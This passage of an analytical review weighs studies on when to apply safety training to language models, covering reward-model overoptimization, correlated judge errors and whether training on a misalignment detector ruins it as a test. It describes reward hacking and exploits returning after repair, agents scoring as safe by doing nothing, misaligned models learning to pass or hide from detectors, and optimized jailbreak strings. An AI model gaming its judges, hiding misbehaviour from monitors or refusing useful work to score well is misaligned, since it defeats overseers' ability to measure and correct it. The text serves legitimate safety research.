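Conditional training gave the best balance of scores and capabilities. It cut the average toxicity score of the model's writing from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and the score was still falling when training ended.

For the late versions, the researchers took ordinary models 50% or 90% of the way through pretraining and used conditional training only for the remaining 1.66 billion or 330 million tokens. Neither version matched conditional training from the start. On personal information, where lower scores are better, the final score was 0.0013 with conditional training throughout, 0.0018 with it only in the second half and 0.0023 with it only in the last tenth. Another language model then spent ten rounds looking for prompts that would provoke leaks. It took all ten rounds to push the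 model with conditional training throughout to a score that a fine-tuned model reached after one.

Even the shorter late phase used a tenth of all the training text, far more than developers usually use for fine-tuning. But the early version received two to ten times as much feedback as the late versions, and Korbak and colleagues link the result to the amount of feedback.

The larger problem for the dispute over gaming is that the same scorers labeled the training text and evaluated the finished models, including in the search for hostile prompts. Suppose Detoxify misses one toxic sentence in five. A model that learned to avoid only the text Detoxify flags would get a toxicity score near zero but still write about a fifth as much toxic text as before. The thirteenfold drop in the score could therefore reflect a much smaller drop in toxicity.

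The paper has no measure of safety independent of the classifier. Its other tests cover capabilities and the variety of the model's writing. They show that the model kept its language skills under conditional training, which rules out the crudest kind of gaming, where a model scores as safe because its language skills have broken down. With unlikelihood training, the model held up best against prompts meant to provoke toxic text, as scored by the classifier, but it became very bad at predicting the last word of a passage.

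Korbak and colleagues single out toxicity and personal information as the tasks where early feedback had a significant lead. On the third task, code style, the checker comes much closer to defining its target than the other two scorers do. If part of the early advantage came from satisfying imperfect scorers, we would expect a smaller lead on code style, but code and prose differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show that it did.

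All five methods train on fixed text, so the models could not search for high-scoring outputs. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty for the late phase, which was the only part of the study that could have shown a model searching for a scorer's mistakes. They left it out because it did worse than the other methods.

### Whether early safety training survives later training

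*Safety Pretraining* tested a larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, and a wider set of changes to the training text. The researchers rewrote risky web pages to explain the danger, for example as a conversation between a parent and a child. They turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and then into educational articles about why the request was wrong. They also scattered a harm tag through unsafe documents. When the trained model generates text, a procedure called SafeBeam tracks several candidate continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag.

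Every model then went through the same safety fine-tuning, after which they all complied with almost no harmful requests. The differences appeared only after further fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics.

| Pretraining text | Compliance with harmful requests after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 38.8% |
| Only the documents rated safest | 43.8% |
| With rewritten risky documents | 33.6% |
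| With refusal dialogues as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education as well | 20.0% |
| With harm tags as well | 8.4% |

In the second row, the text with the best safety rating produced a less safe model than the unmodified text, probably because a model that has never read about harm doesn't learn how to respond to it. This is a small example of Goodhart's law, and it happened without the model searching for ways to raise the rating.

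In the paper's test of timing, harm tags in pretraining led to about 8% compliance after the mathematics training, while harm tags only in fine-tuning led to about 30%. Much of this difference may come from the rewritten pages, refusals and moral education rather than from starting early, because the late version followed ordinary pretraining and the early version's 8% matches the result for the full set of changes.

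*Beyond Safe Data* makes a cleaner comparison, between a model that saw safety labels in both pretraining and fine-tuning and one that saw them only in fine-tuning. A small classifier labeled each passage of about 100 words as safe or unsafe, and the researchers inserted the label after the passage. The model trained with labels in both stages recognized 91% of unsafe answers and the other 80%, although the first also raised slightly more false alarms. Both stayed safe after training on mathematics. When the researchers fine-tuned them on harmful examples, the model that had seen labels only in fine-tuning soon stopped checking its own answers, while the other kept checking for longer.

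That durability depended on two measures taken by the developer. The researchers mixed about 30 examples from the model's earlier fine-tuning data into the new training data, and they began each answer with the marker that opens a verdict. Without these measures, the early-trained model's rate of harmful compliance was 79.5% instead of 7% after harmful fine-tuning, and about 21% instead of 0% even after harmless fine-tuning.

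The researchers judged compliance with a different model from the labeling classifier, so these gains are more likely to be real than Korbak and colleagues' drop in toxicity. But the model with early verdicts also had far more safety training in total. The late-only model improved quickly at recognizing unsafe answers as the researchers increased its size from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Some gap remained, but the benefit of an early start may be smaller in the much larger models that companies deploy.

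The same paper includes a toy experiment with a perfect safety signal. The researchers invented a set of drugs and effects, and counted a statement as harmful only if it named a drug for causing a given injury. They removed every such statement but kept warnings such as "drug B leads to heart failure". From these warnings, the model learned to infer which drug would cause a given injury. It gave harmful answers 31% of the time when an attacker supplied the opening words, and 43% of the time after harmless fine-tuning. A model can therefore look safer than it is even when the safety signal is accurate and without gaming a score. An experiment on gaming needs to distinguish this failure from exploitation.

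### Changing the start time

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* varied when the changes from *Safety Pretraining* began. The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the changes at the start, after 20% of the tokens or after 60%. Before the changes began, the models trained only on documents rated safe. A fourth model trained only on such documents throughout. The researchers tested all four with ordinary sampling and with SafeBeam.

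| Test | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics training | About 20% | 0% |
| Against optimized jailbreaks | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

After pretraining, the model that had read only safe documents was the least safe under ordinary sampling, which fits the earlier result.

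SafeBeam probably works better with an early start because it relies on the model's estimate of when a harm tag is coming, and more practice improves that estimate. A simple classifier could also separate safe from unsafe text more easily using the models' internal activity when the changes had begun earlier, especially with tags. For ordinary sampling, the researchers hypothesize, but did not test, that a model can absorb safety more deeply once it understands language, while one that starts too soon picks up shallow rules.

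Starting earlier also meant more safety text. The changes covered all 600 billion tokens in the first model, 480 billion in the second and 240 billion in the third. If only the amount mattered, the first model should always have done best, but it didn't. This is reasonable evidence that timing or the opening safe-only phase matters. But the researchers' error bars measure only the variation from repeated sampling of answers, not how much the results would vary if the pretraining were repeated.

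The success of the later starts is little evidence that too much safety training backfires, because the changes consisted of rewritten text, with no reward that the model could learn to raise. The models also did not seem to get safer just by refusing more. With ordinary sampling, models that started at 0% or 20% complied with harmless requests slightly more often than those that started later.

The bottom row of the table is closer to what the critics predict. With SafeBeam, the model with the longest safety training did best on plain requests but lost its lead when the researchers spent 500 steps optimizing a string of characters to make it comply. Plain requests had made the model look safer than it was. But an attacker found this weakness after training had finished, and the attack aimed to make the model begin with "Sure", not to fool a safety signal.

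In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied when models with 6.9 billion parameters were trained on documents about AI systems that face a temptation, such as a chance to avoid shutdown, and choose well. They used other language models to write millions of these documents. They then asked the trained models to pick between a good and a bad action in thousands of similar situations. When tested before post-training, models that had seen the documents throughout training chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for models trained without them. On questions for which the researchers had written no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

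Other models got such documents only in the last 9% of base training or only in the last 1%. After post-training, the model that had them throughout made bad choices 13.2% of the time, against 15.2% for the model that had them only in the last 1%, which saw about a tenth as many. A two-point gap is small with one training run per condition, so adding the documents only at the end seems to have given most of the benefit.

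The two late versions used the same 500 million tokens of documents, so they are the most closely matched in amount among these studies. Adding the documents later changed the models' choices more before post-training, but the pattern was less clear afterward. The comparison gives no reason to think that the same safety text works better when added earlier, although both versions added it late by the standards of pretraining.

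Tice and colleagues also trained models on documents about AI systems behaving badly. Before post-training, the model trained on these documents throughout made bad choices 51% of the time, compared with 45% for the model trained without extra documents. After identical post-training, it made fewer bad choices than that model. Some models trained on the documents late still made more bad choices after post-training. These results are some evidence against the claim that bad habits persist because a model learned them early. But the models were only trained on descriptions of misconduct, and an exploit that training has repeatedly rewarded might be harder to remove.

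### A separate safety phase that lasted

Late safety training does not always wear off the way it did after the mathematics training. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on tasks involving simulated tools. Most of the requests were legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without saying by how much. Before safety training, one model guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record. Afterward, it asked the user for the dose.

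Plaut trained the models on comparisons that favored safer behavior, then on comparisons that favored more helpful behavior, using direct preference optimization each time. To measure how much of the first phase survived, he calculated

persistence = (S_both − S_helpful) / (S_safe − S_helpful),

where each S is the safety score, from 0 to 3, after both phases, after helpfulness training alone or after safety training alone. If helpfulness training alone gave a score of 1.5 and safety training alone gave 2.5, a score of 2.34 after both would mean that 84% of the gain had survived. That was the average across the four models. In the opposite order, safety training erased nearly all the gains in helpfulness.

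The result weakens the general claim that a separate safety phase is only a thin layer over what pretraining taught. It doesn't contradict the studies of refusal, because asking for a missing dose is a different skill from declining a harmful request and may conflict less with helpfulness. Plaut also couldn't rule out that his helpfulness training was too weak to undo much.

Plaut's scoring method is a good example for research on gaming. Two language models rated the training examples separately. Plaut then tested each trained model on tasks it had not seen, using the rater that had not been used in its training. A model that had learned only one rater's quirks would have scored badly with the other.

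Both raters followed the same instructions, however, so a second rater could not correct a mistake in them. The highest safety score requires actions that carry almost no risk, so an agent can usually earn it by doing nothing. When the request is to send firefighters to a burning building, though, doing nothing may be the most dangerous choice. Across all the training runs, safety gains came with roughly proportional losses in helpfulness, even though the data included behavior that scored well on both. Some of the safety gains may therefore have come from models learning that doing nothing is an easy way to score well.

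### A reward during pretraining

Only Tan and colleagues rewarded a model's own outputs during pretraining, the kind of training critics worry about most. They started from a pretrained model and ran 2,000 more steps, with a judge choosing among the model's attempts. The model's average score on five safety tests rose from 76.9 to 91.1. For the final scoring, they used a much larger model from another developer.

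Performance generally improved as the model made more attempts per passage, from 1 to 16. More attempts give the judge more to choose from, which increases the optimization pressure on its signal, as in best-of-n sampling. If the model had mainly been learning to exploit that judge, scores from the separate judge used for evaluation should have stopped improving at some point, but they did not within this range. Both judges used the same written question about whether a text was safe, so a flaw in that question could have skewed both sets of scores.

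Tan and colleagues also trained models from scratch, and in those models the reward contributed little to safety. Ordinary pretraining gave a safety score of 85.2. Training on safer rewrites of the text, without a judge, raised the score to 96.7. Letting a judge choose between a rewrite and the model's own attempt raised it only slightly further, to 97.5. The judge mainly improved the quality of the writing.

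The model that went through ordinary pretraining from scratch had a safety score of 85.2, well above the fully pretrained model's 76.9, but its writing won only 1.3% of quality comparisons against that model's. It probably scored higher mostly because incoherent text is seldom harmful. Early in training, a safety score therefore partly measures incompetence, and rewarding safety alone at that stage would favor incompetent models.

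The experiment shows that a safety reward can work during pretraining without obvious gaming. Because it had no late phase for comparison, it doesn't show whether the same reward would have worked better, or been exploited less, at the end of training.

### The missing experiment

To test the critics' claim, a study would need to compare early with late safety training, use similar amounts of it in each case, reward the model's own outputs, and measure safety separately from the reward. No study so far has done all four.

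| Study | Early compared with late | Similar amounts | Reward on own outputs | Separate safety measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| *Safety Pretraining* | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| *Beyond Safe Data* | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Tice and colleagues | Yes | For the two late versions | No | Yes |
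| Plaut | No | Not applicable | No | Yes |
| Tan and colleagues | No | Not applicable | Yes | Yes |

A decisive experiment would start two models from the same random weights and give them the same text, capability training and fixed judge. One would receive the safety reward in small doses throughout training, and the other would receive it all at the end. The judge would have to score quality as well as safety, or the early model could earn its reward by writing nonsense.

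To put the same pressure on both models, the researchers could adjust the strength of the safety reward until d_safety, each model's distance from a copy trained without the reward, is equal. They should also compare the models at the same judge score. If both score 95% but one is less safe according to independent labels, that model has gamed the judge more, regardless of how many steps it took.

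The labels should come from people and from judges with differently worded instructions. They should concentrate on outputs that the training judge passed as safe, since successful gaming would be found there. If 2% of one model's passed outputs were unsafe and 4% of the other's, the researchers would need about 1,100 labeled outputs from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also need several training runs per schedule.

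Researchers could also train two models on fixed text selected by the same judge, using the text throughout training for one and at the end for the other. If the early schedule led to more gaming with the reward but not with fixed text, the likely cause would be optimizing the model for high scores. If it led to more gaming in both cases, early safety training itself would be the more likely cause.

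This experiment would take a lot of compute, but a large laboratory could run it. Each pretraining run in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* used 32 Nvidia H100 chips for six or seven days. Four schedules with three runs each would take about 2,500 chip-days at that size, not counting the compute for the judge and the copies without a safety reward. A model with 1.7 billion parameters is probably too weak to work out that a judge is grading it and plan around that, so even a clear result would apply mainly to simpler exploits.

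## Whether retraining or combining safety signals removes the flaw

Developers can retrain a safety signal as the model changes, or score every answer with several signals whose mistakes differ. But most arguments against a continuous safety reward assume a single signal that keeps the same blind spots throughout training, and Byrnes's dilemma about fixed judges doesn't cover retraining.

### Retraining the reward model in rounds

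Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied retraining in a loop (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). Each round had four steps:

1. The current model, with 410 million parameters, wrote two answers to each of 1,000 requests.
2. A gold scorer with 7 billion parameters picked the better answer.
3. The researchers trained a new reward model, usually with 70 million parameters, on these comparisons.
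4. They trained the 410-million-parameter model against it for 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning, with a weak KL penalty.

They ran four rounds, repeating most setups with eight random seeds. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the model had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at those distances, provided the model was reset to the same starting point before each round. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score also narrowed. However, the gains diminished after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth in every setup.

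The researchers tried different ways of handling comparisons from earlier rounds. Pooling all of them worked best, especially at distances of 50 to 200 nats. This was partly because the pool had more data, with 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round. But a reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first round's model, which was trained on the same number. Comparisons between answers from an already optimized model therefore seem to be more useful, probably because those answers contain the exploits that the last reward model missed.

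Keeping the old reward models was less useful than pooling the data. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the models' scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' weights. At 70 million parameters, none of these methods clearly beat using the newest reward model alone. At 160 million, averaging the scores or taking the lowest came close to pooling the data.

Developers can repeatedly retrain a reward model on the outputs of a model optimized against it, but this loop isn't guaranteed to settle. Ideally, it would reach a point where retraining no longer changes the reward model. An existing theorem guarantees steady progress toward that point, but only if small changes in the reward model cause small changes in the optimized model's outputs. Reinforcement learning generally violates this condition.

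### What early overoptimization leaves behind

The most important result for continuous training comes from Wolf and colleagues' comparison of three starting points for each round: the original fine-tuned model, the previous round's model, and a blend of the two models' weights.

Restarting each round was the most robust method. Models that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered. Their average gold scores were no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Models that restarted improved every round, even though the researchers had sampled comparisons for them in the same way. Blending improved the average but could not fix the runs that had overoptimized most.

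If a late safety phase goes wrong, developers can discard it, repair the reward model and run the phase again. This is harder when the safety reward has been active since early pretraining, because going back to a model from before the exploit also means discarding the capabilities learned since. Developers could save copies during training and return to the last one without the exploit, but they would have to know when it began.

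Still, the experiment is harsher than a sensible continuous schedule would be. The first round trained the model far past the peak in its gold score, which a safety reward with a low weight might never do. Wolf and colleagues also attribute part of the failure to the model's answers becoming too uniform for reinforcement learning to find better ones. Their loop contained nothing to restore variety, but the ordinary text and capability tasks mixed into a continuous schedule might restore it.

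Retraining can also hide an exploit without removing it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a model that learned to exploit a flawed reward with three known kinds of loophole. After 80 steps of training on the true reward, it exploited loopholes only 3% of the time. When the researchers restored the flawed reward, the rate reached 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

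This partly supports the claim that early exploits become habits. The misconduct that Tice and colleagues' models had only read about did not last in the same way, so rewarding these exploits in training may have helped them persist. Suppose a final safety phase lasts 100 steps and its judge has a blind spot that an earlier judge also had. At the rates in this experiment, a fresh model would finish the phase before exploitation took hold, but a model that had already learned the exploit would be using it before the phase ended. The old habit earns reward only if the flaw comes back, so developers using a continuous schedule could limit the danger by testing each new judge against every exploit found so far.

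### New exploits after each repair

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues found that retraining helped less with a larger model, which had 35 billion parameters and was trained to reply as a clinical counselor. The reward model had learned from about 30,000 comparisons based on psychologists' judgments. The counselor's reward score rose throughout training, but its score on a separate counseling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by step 200. About 60% of its replies came to start with "Okay".

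The researchers collected 20 such habits and built about 15,000 new comparisons in which the worse reply showed at least one of them. They added these to the original data, retrained the reward model and started again. The benchmark score rose and fell as before, and most of the exploits were new. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary test comparisons had barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%.

The test may somewhat understate how much retraining helps. No psychologist judged the new comparisons, and the preferred replies had to score in the old reward model's top quarter. The new reward model therefore learned some of the old one's scoring patterns along with the corrections. In Wolf and colleagues' loop, the gold scorer supplied new judgments every round, which may be why retraining helped more there.

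Repairing the signal during training worked better. Every five steps, a larger language model read 32 recent replies and could write a penalty for one habit that the reward model seemed to favor. A judge then deducted half a point whenever a reply showed a penalized habit. With this method, the trained model finished at 3.80 instead of 3.37. The method can only respond to exploits that already appear in the trained model's replies, but can do so before they spread.

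Written grading criteria also need repeated repair. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), one model looks for answers that score higher than they should, and the criteria are then tightened against them. After the first repair, the model found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases. A second repair fixed those. But after repair, the honest answer outscored the exploit on only 33% of the affected tasks, up from 0.1% before.

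*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) ran 100 rounds of patching in five simulated environments, and new loopholes kept accumulating to the end. The loopholes also became subtler, because many patches banned an exploit's wording but left its mechanism intact. Wang and colleagues warn of a similar outcome when developers update an evaluator alongside a model, since the two can converge on reward hacking that is harder to detect.

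*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a more hopeful theoretical result about using comparisons to correct a flawed reward. It proves that once a further correction no longer changes the best policy, that policy performs at least as well as the reference policy. The proof assumes, among other things, that the comparisons are accurate and that the repaired reward agrees with all of them. However, a policy that performs at least as well as the reference can still be unsafe.

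### Two classifiers with different mistakes

The case for combining signals starts from simple multiplication. Suppose that two classifiers each miss 10% of unsafe outputs, and training accepts an output only if both pass it. If their mistakes are independent, an unsafe output gets past both 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If they make exactly the same mistakes, the second classifier adds nothing and the figure stays at 10%. In between, with a correlation of φ between their mistakes,

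joint miss rate = 0.01 + 0.09φ.

If the two classifiers' errors have a correlation of 0.39, which is realistic for today's judge models, the combined miss rate is 4.5%. Adding the second classifier then roughly halves the misses, whereas it would cut them by a factor of ten if the errors were independent.

Training can make the remaining misses more common. An output gets full reward if it fools both classifiers and none if it fools only one, so training can reinforce only the mistakes the classifiers share, however rare those were at the start.

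To see how long a second classifier delays the return of unsafe outputs, suppose that 10% of a model's outputs are unsafe and that training quickly removes those that either classifier catches. Suppose also that a task reward favors the remaining unsafe outputs enough to raise their odds by 5% each round.

| Safety signal | Unsafe outputs missed | Rounds until half of all outputs are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
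| One classifier | 10% | 92 |
| Two classifiers, correlation 0.39 | 4.5% | 109 |
| Two classifiers, independent mistakes | 1% | 139 |

Cutting the misses tenfold delays the outcome by only 47 rounds, because the missed outputs multiply at the same rate as before. That delay could be enough for a short safety phase. A phase that runs throughout training would need many more independent classifiers, or a task reward that doesn't favor unsafe outputs. Combining classifiers helps more if the outputs they all miss become so rare that the model never produces one.

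### Ensembles of reward models

Early experiments with ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models, were encouraging. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They tried two cautious ways of combining the scores. One takes the lowest of the five. The other takes the average and subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

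reward = mean − λ × variance.

To imitate human disagreement, the researchers made a quarter of the labels wrong. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, neither cautious score led to overoptimization, and gold scores were up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model. Reinforcement learning was harder to control and also required a KL penalty. A small penalty of 0.01 was enough for the ensemble, but a single reward model needed one 20 times as strong, which noticeably reduced quality.

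Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google (2023) were less optimistic after using real human preferences in *Helping or Herding?*. They trained 25 reward models for each task and size. Some differed only in their fine-tuning seed, while others had also been pretrained separately. The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed more and more as a language model trained against one of them.

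Ensembles of separately pretrained reward models worked better. When the researchers used the largest of them to choose among candidate summaries, the chosen summary beat the original model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models. This suggests that fine-tuning one base model five times produces safety classifiers with much the same blind spots.

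Even in the better ensembles, the reward models shared faults. A chat model trained for helpfulness came to write lists in about 50% of its answers, although only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the model was rewarded for general quality, and became short and vague when it was rewarded for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training moves a model's outputs far from the data the reward models learned from, where the reward models can all be wrong in the same direction. A penalty for disagreement has no effect on such outputs, because the reward models agree.

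Using models from different developers doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a model on grade-school mathematics by rewarding it when an evaluator judged its answer correct. At first this worked about as well as checking the answers. With much longer training, the model learned to get the evaluator's approval with empty claims that its answer was the only logical conclusion, and its accuracy collapsed.

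In that run, the model evaluated itself using its latest weights, so updating the evaluator along with the model had not prevented the collapse. The researchers then averaged its verdict with those of three models from other developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy eventually collapsed again because the model had found phrases that worked on most of the evaluators.

### How much independence judges really have

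*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far the mistakes of leading models overlap. Nine models from seven families judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair also had labels from 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such case.

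The average correlation between two judges' mistakes was 0.39, the figure used above. A standard formula converts it into a number of independent judges:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ),

where J is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation. Nine judges come to about 2.2, and no number of similar judges could exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Kohli found nearly the same effective number when judges chose between two answers, which is closer to what a reward model does.

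These judges were reading fixed text that nobody had optimized to fool them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, add the effect of search. If every judge's error has variance σ², the variance of their average error is

σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Adding judges lowers the variance of their average error toward σ²ρ but not below it, where σ² is the variance of one judge's error and ρ is the correlation between judges' errors. When a search picks the best-scoring of K answers, the winner's score overstates its quality by up to about √(2v ln K) on average, where v is the variance of the average error. In one set of tests, averaging four judges reduced this variance only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent judges would. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a search using those four judges can compare about 32,000 answers before the overstatement is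 as large as it is with one judge and 1,000 answers. By the formula for best-of-n sampling, that raises the usable KL divergence from 5.9 to 9.4 nats, so combining the judges allows only about 60% more optimization.

In a test on math problems, using five judges instead of one to choose among 32 answers raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points. More complex ways of weighting the judges did not clearly beat a simple average.

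Developers also cannot find shared errors by comparing the judges with one another. If every judge scores apologetic answers two points too high, the scores are identical to those the judges would give if apologetic answers really were two points better. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general, so developers need outside evidence of quality, such as human labels or an exact check, to detect a shared error.

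Another approach is to assume the worst about the errors. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, suppose only that the proxy has a known correlation r with the true reward on the original model's behavior. They then train against the least favorable true reward that fits this correlation. If both rewards are in units of their standard deviation, the true improvement is at least

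rG − √(1 − r²) × √(D − G²),

where G is the gain in proxy reward and D, the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the model's behavior has moved. D can never be less than G². The formula guarantees an improvement only if D is less than G²/(1 − r²). That limit is 5.3 times G² when r is 0.9, but only 1.2 times G² when r is 0.4, the value the researchers chose for their language-model experiment. With a weakly correlated signal, then, almost any movement that does not directly raise the proxy reward cancels the guarantee.

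That is awkward for continuous training, where capability training moves the model a long way for reasons unrelated to safety. The guarantee is also pessimistic by design, and a model can improve without it. In the language-model experiment, an ensemble improved true reward only slightly over the original model and did worse than the new method in the worst case.

### Fresh labels and stronger judges

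Both answers to the objection depend on information from outside the loop. When Rentschler and Roberts gave the evaluator the correct answer for only 1% of the problems, the late collapse largely disappeared. If safety training scored 100,000 outputs at each stage, 1% would be 1,000 checked outputs per stage. But checking a long piece of code for hidden sabotage takes far more work than checking the number at the end of a mathematics problem, and the checker may still be wrong.

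Judge models can replace only some human labels. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of true labels required by more than half. An evaluation that needs 10,000 human labels without a judge would still need at least 5,000 with one. Wolf and colleagues avoided this problem because their gold scorer was 17 times the size of the model in training, but a laboratory training the world's most capable model has no such scorer.

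This limit matters less early in training. A half-trained model is weaker than the finished models its developer already has, so those models can judge it well for most of a continuous schedule, as long as the developer also trains them on the kind of text a half-trained model produces. Good judges become scarce at the end, when the new model catches up with them, and a late safety phase takes place entirely in that period. A continuous schedule could supervise the model most strongly early on and rely less on the final phase, but only if the model doesn't learn early exploits that the judges, by then weaker relative to the model, would miss at the end.

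Using more judges in training has another drawback, since a judge that contributes to the reward can no longer independently check the result.

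## Whether training on a safety signal ruins it as a test

A model will usually score well with a judge that helped to train it, whether it has become safe or has only learned what the judge misses. Developers who apply a safety reward throughout training could therefore lose that judge as a test of safety. How much this matters depends on how much safer the training actually makes the model and which other tests developers still have.

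### Discarding failures or training on them

Matt MacDermott argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* that developers should use such tests only to accept or reject finished models. He imagines developers with a list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that is safe and doesn't just appear so. An idea picked at random produces an aligned model only 10% of the time. The developers have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. But the test is easy to game, since any misaligned model that fails could pass after a very small change to its weights.

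In MacDermott's example, 100 of 1,000 finished models are aligned and 900 are misaligned. If the developers test the models at the end and discard the failures, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned models remain, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If they instead penalize failure during training, MacDermott expects the misaligned models to make the small change that lets them pass. Nearly all 1,000 models would then pass, and a model that passes would have only a 10% chance of being aligned. He grants that only the 50% figure follows from the mathematics, because nobody can be sure how training will go under the penalty.

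He compares this to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks strangers to translate a phrase and pays the first one who can. That person probably speaks French. Bob puts the phrase and the prize on a poster, and the first passer-by uses ChatGPT to translate it.

Discarding models that fail also puts only limited optimization pressure on the test, whereas training on the test has no such limit. In the example, 18% of models pass, so keeping only those changes the mix of models by ln(1/0.18), or about 1.7 nats, however many attempts it takes. But developers also look at the scores of failed models when they decide what to try next, which gradually fits their methods to the test. MacDermott accepts this but says this kind of overfitting has been much less of a problem in machine learning than overfitting from training on the test.

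He concedes that discarding failures achieves little when the numbers are worse. If only 1% of attempts produce an aligned model, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, discarding the models that fail raises the chance of alignment from 1% to about 2%.

### When training on the test works better

One commenter on MacDermott's post objected that there is nothing special about the mix of models that training produces without the test. What matters is how training on the test changes both the share of models that are aligned and the share of misaligned models that pass. Bayes' rule combines the two:

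odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models).

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is the pass rate of aligned models divided by that of misaligned models. In MacDermott's example it is 90%/10% = 9, so a pass raises the probability that a model is aligned from 10% to 50%. If training on the test lets every model pass, the ratio falls to 1 and a pass is no longer evidence of alignment. Training on the test then beats discarding the models that fail only if it raises the base rate of aligned models from 10% to more than 50%.

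Suppose the test keeps some of its value, and aligned models are still three times as likely to pass as misaligned ones. A model that passes is then more likely than not to be aligned if the base rate of aligned models is above 25%. But with a badly chosen test, passing can become evidence of misalignment. For example, if developers reward a model for confessing few mistakes, misaligned models might learn to confess none, while mostly aligned ones still confess theirs. If misaligned models became twice as likely to pass as aligned ones, the base rate would have to exceed 67%.

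MacDermott's conclusion therefore depends on his assumption that training on the test leaves the base rate at 10%. The experiments with reward models give some reason to doubt this, since true quality usually rose before it fell, but they don't show that a safety signal could raise the base rate to 50%.

His developers can also retry without limit, and on average they need 5.6 attempts before a model passes. If they can make only three attempts and deploy the last model when all three fail, the deployed model has a 23% chance of being aligned. With a single attempt the chance is 10%, the same as with no test at all. Training on the test could then be the better choice even if it produced an aligned model much less often. Developers who refuse to deploy a model that failed keep the 50% chance that a deployed model is aligned, but 55% of the time they have no model to deploy after three attempts.

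The attempts also have to be independent. Another commenter expected alignment to be either fairly easy, so that many ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if the first model fails and the second passes, the results cancel out and the chance returns to 10%. Developers who kept trying until a model passed would end up with an aligned one only 10% of the time. A laboratory's successive runs share most of their data and methods, so its case probably falls somewhere between this one and MacDermott's.

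### Testing and training while the model is weak

Those who favor training on a safety test early argue that a weak model cannot yet fake good behavior. They add that a model's values may become fixed early in training, so rewarding good behavior before that point might shape them, while starting afterward might only teach the model to pretend.

The first point holds for deliberate deception, but a weak model can still learn shallow exploits by chance. The evidence on early values is mixed. Bad tendencies that models learned from documents mostly faded, but a rewarded exploit came back quickly once the flawed reward returned. Neither result shows that good values learned early would last.

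Developers can also test a model early without training on the test. If they test each model a tenth of the way through training and discard the failures, 5.6 attempts take about as much compute as 1.5 full runs. A model that passes could still become misaligned during the rest of training, so they would need another test at the end.

### How much depends on a held-out test

Neel Nanda and Bronson Schoen disagreed about whether training on a safety signal ruins it as a test, in the comments on Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). Nanda thinks the strongest objection to training on a model's internal activity is that it could ruin that activity as a test. But he thinks it is not yet settled whether internal activity makes a useful test, and says there are no lie detectors he trusts.

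Schoen answered that the case against such training rests on having a detector held out of training. Developers who train on a model's behavior can still check its chain of thought and then its internal activity. If they train on the internal activity and stop seeing bad behavior, the model may have hidden it, and they have no deeper signal to check. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any useful technique that nobody has shown to cause hiding, which he thinks puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

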